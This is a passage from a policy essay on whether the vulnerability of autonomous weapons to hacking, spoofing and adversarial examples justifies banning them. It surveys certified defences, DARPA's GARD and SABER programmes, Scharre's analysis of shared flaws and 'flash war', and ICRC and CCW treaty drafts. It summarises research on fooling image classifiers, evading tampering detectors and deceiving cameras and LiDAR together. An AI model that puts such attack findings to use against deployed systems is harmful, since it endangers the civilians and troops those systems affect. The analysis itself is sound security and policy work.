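Certified defences do come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets that label, no change smaller than

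R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel shifts. With σ = 0.5 and 99 percent agreement, R is about 1.16. The attack on the linear classifier above has size √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the guarantee would just cover it. A sticker that turned 100 pixels from black to white would have size 10, far outside the guarantee, although it would cover only 1 percent of the picture. The guarantee also says only that the label will stay the same, not that it was right in the first place.

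The warping attack on radar images shows these limits. Against one classifier, it succeeded 82 percent of the time with no defence, 80 percent with randomised smoothing and 63 percent with adversarial training. Warping can change many pixels a lot while the picture looks much the same, so the attack probably fell outside the range of changes these defences were built for.

Another defense is to check each image for signs of tampering and refuse to act on suspicious ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten such detectors with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

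A weapon can also compare several sensors, which makes it harder to fool, because a painted pattern that deceives a camera may do nothing to a thermal image. But Cao, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used specially shaped objects to deceive a camera and a laser scanner at once, in tests of self-driving software. The designers must also decide what the weapon does when its sensors disagree. If it fires only when two sensors both identify a tank, a civilian bus is safer, but an enemy can hide a tank by fooling either one. An army may not accept a rule that protects bystanders but makes the weapon easier to defeat.

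### DARPA's programmes and their critics

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to improve these defences. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) quotes the call for proposals, which described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" because defences might prove much harder to develop than attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme aimed to explain where the weaknesses come from, develop defences against broad categories of attack, and test them in realistic scenarios. Its public results include Armory, a platform for testing defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which gives developers standard attacks and defences to try on their own models; and a set of images of physical adversarial patches.

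DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024. In the CSIS transcript *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, says GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. "State-of-the-art" means the best available, which is a much weaker claim than the "guaranteeing" in the programme's name.

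Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, was optimistic in a more limited way. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, a podcast interview, he called the contest between attack and defence a game of cat and mouse and doubted that any defence would be "perfect forever". He hoped that developers using shared tools could distribute each new defence as soon as someone invented it. On this view, the problem can be managed like ordinary computer security. But that depends on frequent updates, which a munition stored in a depot for two years may not have received.

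Many defences have failed when researchers tried to break them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine new defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculations harder. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

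Scores have nevertheless improved. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of everyday objects, the best models around 2018 resisted strong attacks on about 45 percent of images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reached 75 percent, compared with about 94 percent on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, it reached 62 percent. This is real progress on a narrow problem, since the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Even under that restriction, a quarter or more of the images remain open to attack.

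In these tests, the attacker knows everything about the model. An enemy would usually know less, at least until they recovered an unexploded munition and could study the copy inside. Russia and Ukraine routinely take apart each other's drones, so an army would be unwise to count on secrecy for long.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to find out how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. DARPA's *SABER* page says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan to assemble a team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield conditions. The team will have to deal with several sensors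 at once, because the ground vehicles carry cameras and laser scanners and the aircraft carry ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026).

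SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in 2025 that no well-developed capability existed for assessing the vulnerabilities of AI-enabled systems already deployed. By then, Directive 3000.09 had for two years required AI in autonomous weapons to withstand adversarial attacks. The Pentagon was asking for assurance that, by its own research agency's account, it did not yet have a good way to obtain. This counts against the claim that the defences are good enough, but it doesn't establish the second premise, that they cannot be good enough.

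Better attack teams would still miss some failures. In *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR study, Arthur Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems will meet data in war that is incomplete, poor, false or contradictory, and that this will cause some unavoidable and unpredictable failures. Testers can know that such failures will happen but not which ones, because they cannot reproduce every combination of weather, terrain, damage and enemy behaviour. The argument seems right, but it applies much more strongly to some weapons than to others. A gun that recognises fast objects approaching a ship over open water will meet far fewer surprises than a munition that searches a town for tanks.

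## What a successful attack could do, and whether a ban follows

Since no defence stops every attack, the case for a ban depends partly on how much harm a successful attack would do. The third premise is that autonomy makes that harm worse. Paul Scharre argues this in detail in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Scharre, who had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, wrote the study at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do between starting to go wrong and a person stopping it. This depends on the weapon's ammunition, range and speed, and on how long people take to notice and intervene. Damage potential is the same whether a hacker, a spoofed signal or an ordinary bug caused the failure.

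### The value of someone who can stop

Scharre imagines the same targeting fault in four weapons that attack radars. One is HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be fired at a known or likely radar. If it homes in on the wrong object, the crew can stop firing. Another is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It has more chances to find a wrong target, and the crew may be unable to recall the ones already flying, but each can attack only one wrong target.

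The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. The first sends a picture of each target to an operator and waits for approval, while the second attacks without approval. An operator who saw that the first drone had selected friendly radars as targets could refuse, or could halt the mission after one bad strike. The second drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

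An incident in the Kosovo war shows how a person can call off a strike that looks wrong. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was using a missile's onboard camera to steer it towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the same check would have caught a false position planted by an enemy.

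Human checks sometimes fail. Crews were at the consoles for both fatal Patriot shootdowns in 2003. In the second, according to Scharre, the operator made the battery ready to fire in response to a false missile track, unaware or forgetting that it would then fire by itself. Scharre argues that human involvement still kept two accidents from becoming many. That is plausible, but the Army had put its Patriots on standby after the first shootdown, and this did not prevent the second.

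### One failure or a thousand

Scharre also argues that people don't share flaws the way copies of a weapon do. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one at once.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons. In one version, each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. In the other, the weapons share a flaw, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an enemy exploits it during the operation. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in both versions, but the outcomes are very different:

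| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

An army can plan for a low, steady rate of accidents. But a flaw shared by all 1,000 weapons would probably never show up in exercises, and the one time it mattered, all of them might attack the army's own troops. Scharre calls this "mass fratricide".

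The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also less meaningful for an attack than for an accident, because an enemy who finds a flaw can wait to exploit it until the most weapons are in the air. Scharre warns against trusting such figures even for accidents. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

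### Three objections

Enemies can hijack remotely operated weapons too, and drones that share a control network also share that network's flaws. In 2015 two hackers showed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. An intruder with the same power over a Reaper drone could fire its missiles. But the intruder would have to keep control of the drone and pick its targets, and the crew would probably notice it had lost control. Someone who corrupts an autonomous weapon's target recognition doesn't need to do anything more, because the weapon finds the victims itself.

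Scharre thinks cutting the radio link is a poor way to protect against hacking. It closes one route for hackers, but malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the owner loses the means of retaking control. He calls it "a strange choice" to prefer full autonomy out of fear of hacking, since an intrusion might become less likely but its consequences could be far worse.

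A second objection is that operators may be deceived by the same false data as the machine, or may approve whatever it recommends. This seriously weakens the comparison. An operator who sees only a symbol on a screen cannot independently check whether a track is spoofed, and someone supervising hundreds of fast attacks may not notice the problem until most of them are over. Human checks are most useful when the operator has evidence that the software lacks, as the F-15E crew did, and has time to use it.

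I think the third objection is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if everything Scharre says about shared flaws is true. If a commander launches 20 weapons at a time, an attack can turn at most 20. Dividing the fleet of 1,000 into five groups with different software would limit the damage from one flaw to 200 weapons, although it would also give the enemy five programs to search for flaws. Limits on area and duration help in the same way. A hacker might be able to redraw a search area stored in software, but could not give the weapon more fuel or a second warhead.

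The third premise is therefore true of only some autonomous weapons. It fits a large fleet of well-armed drones that no one can reach. It fits a single Harpy much less well, and a ship's gun least of all, because the crew can physically disable the gun.

### Escalation and nuclear risk

The harm could also extend beyond the immediate victims. Scharre worries about drones on patrol during a crisis. A government can send a reusable armed drone to a disputed border before any fighting starts, and if the drone can choose its own targets, it could fire the first shot. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, might trigger that shot with a false radar signal.

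Scharre compares what could follow to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped the Dow Jones index lose nearly 10 percent in minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Other researchers found several causes. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose a pause on two armies whose weapons are reacting to each other. Scharre calls this danger a "flash war", though it remains a conjecture because no such war has happened.

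Nuclear warning systems have produced false data, though these cases did not involve autonomous weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an attack with only five made no sense and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer made American officers believe at first that a Soviet attack was under way, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced a warning of 2,200 missiles. People caught all three errors, and no enemy had caused any of them.

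*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned that AI could fail or be misused in ways that accidentally turn a crisis into a nuclear conflict. It also argued that a state might take destabilising steps merely because it believed a rival's AI threatened its ability to retaliate. A spoofed warning system could start an accidental nuclear conflict, but a nuclear power has little to gain from faking its own attack, so a third party would be the more likely culprit. These risks are a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but a much weaker reason to ban a munition that hunts tanks.

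### What Scharre concludes about a ban

Scharre does not call for a ban. He wants governments to be open about their policies and to agree on common norms. Because some failures are inevitable over a long enough period, he argues that the military need for an autonomous weapon "must be quite high" to justify the risk. He thinks defensive weapons under human supervision clearly meet this test, and at least 30 countries had them by 2016. In the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), he gives the example of systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets, which arrive too fast for any person to react. He is unsure that armies need fully autonomous offensive weapons, and calls the usefulness of those that target people "questionable, at best".

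Scharre later took a similar line. In remarks to the UN's experts, he urged states to work out why they want people involved in the use of force (Scharre, 2017). In an interview with the Harvard International Review, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he listed lack of robustness among the problems of machine learning and said these concerns matter in any high-risk setting, including the military.

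CNA, an American military research organisation, judged in its report *AI and Autonomy in War* that the commonly discussed problems with autonomy posed little real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire. It argued that critics overlook the larger process in which militaries use a weapon. That is a fair point about supervised weapons in a well-run force, but an enemy will look for the weakest parts of that process.

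### Does vulnerable mean unpredictable?

The fourth premise is that such a risk calls for prohibition and not just security requirements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, has proposed a treaty that would combine prohibitions with restrictions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. Operations would also be limited in duration, area and scale, and a person would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon, with self-destruction where necessary.

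The ICRC does not treat vulnerability to attack as enough to make a weapon unpredictable. When it explains which weapons are unlawful by nature, it cites opaque software, machine learning that changes how the weapon functions after activation, and swarms whose behaviour emerges from many interactions. It mentions hacking and spoofing elsewhere, as reasons autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime.

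Enemy interference matters more in its account of individual attacks. Before activating a weapon, the user must consider possible tampering, including adversarial attack, and how the weapon would react to spoofing. If the user cannot sufficiently predict an attack's effects, the attack is unlawful because it amounts to firing blind. The ICRC compares this with using a GPS-guided bomb while the enemy is spoofing GPS, when the user must know how the bomb steers to judge whether using it is lawful. Nobody concludes from this that GPS-guided bombs are unlawful in themselves.

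A supporter of prohibition could still build on the ICRC's reasoning. A weapon avoids the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons only if its users can comply with the law in all its "normal or expected" circumstances of use. Attempts at deception are normal in war, so if nobody can tell how a weapon's classifier will respond to them, the weapon arguably fails this test. But a user can sometimes limit a weapon's effects without predicting how it will fail. A munition confined to open sea where the only vessels are enemy warships may miss them all, but there are no civilians for it to hit. The argument for prohibition is much stronger against a weapon that searches a town.

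### From cybersecurity to effects

The Geneva talks have also moved from naming the attacks to limiting their effects. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk of terrorists getting hold of the weapons. A state could comply by considering these issues, even if it then took no action.

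Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, objected in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that the paragraph "could apply to any weapons system". He was criticising weak drafting, but his point also raises a difficulty for the security objection, because almost every modern weapon needs cybersecurity.

The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea went slightly further in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a proposal to the CCW's group of governmental experts on LAWS. Its voluntary good practices included "providing for" such safeguards, testing realistically, and limiting targets, area and duration.

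The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' provisional draft of 18 December, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. The draft does not mention hacking or spoofing.

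This may protect civilians better than principle (f), because a commander who expects spoofing and cannot limit its effects could not use the weapon, whatever cybersecurity measures its designers had considered. But although the draft says that the weapon itself should not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, it does not address an intruder who changes them. The draft also leaves open what kind of instrument it might become.

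### Is there already a duty to secure weapons?

If existing law already obliged states to secure their weapons, a new treaty would have less to add. *Cybersecurity of weapon systems* (Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel, 2025) examines whether international law and technical standards impose such a duty. One relevant rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* notes that not every state has ratified the protocol, leaving open whether the duty binds the others as customary law. The United States is among those that have not ratified it.

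The article does not mention cybersecurity, but a competent review could hardly ignore it, because a reviewer has to ask how the weapon will behave in its expected circumstances, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it. A state therefore has an indirect duty to consider security. It must not use a weapon that interference would make unlawful, but it need not meet any particular security standard.

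Legal review may also slow defence. In the ICRC's view, a state must repeat the review when a modification affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Retraining a classifier to resist a new camouflage pattern would presumably count. An army that needs to respond to enemy tactics within weeks would have to review its weapons at the same pace, or deploy software it has not properly reviewed.

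### Would the argument ban every networked weapon?

A ban on every weapon that can be hacked or spoofed would also cover modern aircraft, warships and guided missiles. Supporters of prohibition can answer by pointing to the consequences of a successful attack. Their case is much stronger when the software chooses the targets, nobody can stop it in time, and the weapons can reach many civilians or friendly troops. The Reaper's software does not choose its targets. The Phalanx normally has a crew nearby that can disable it. A spoofed GPS-guided bomb may kill people in the wrong place, but it does not search for more targets. A thousand munitions searching a city with no link to an operator would meet all three conditions.

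With this answer, the argument no longer leads to an absurd conclusion, but it also supports a narrower one. The same munitions could be acceptable in small numbers over open sea, so the obvious remedy is to restrict where and how militaries use them. To justify a complete ban, supporters also have to show that such restrictions would fail.

Landmines are the best precedent for supporters of a ban. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most found this inadequate and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. However, they acted on long experience of civilian casualties, and there is no such record for autonomous weapons that an enemy has hacked or deceived. The ICRC answers that bans work best when they come before armies adopt a weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

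The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is evidence that strict controls can make a dangerous military technology safer. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then imposed strict checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre, who describes this record, doubts that armed forces across many countries could apply the same discipline to autonomous weapons. SUBSAFE was also meant to prevent accidents, so its record does not show that similar checks would stop deliberate attacks.

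Governments would find it hard to check each other's security, because a state that opened its code to inspectors would show potential enemies where to attack. But a ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update might be enough to turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous weapon.
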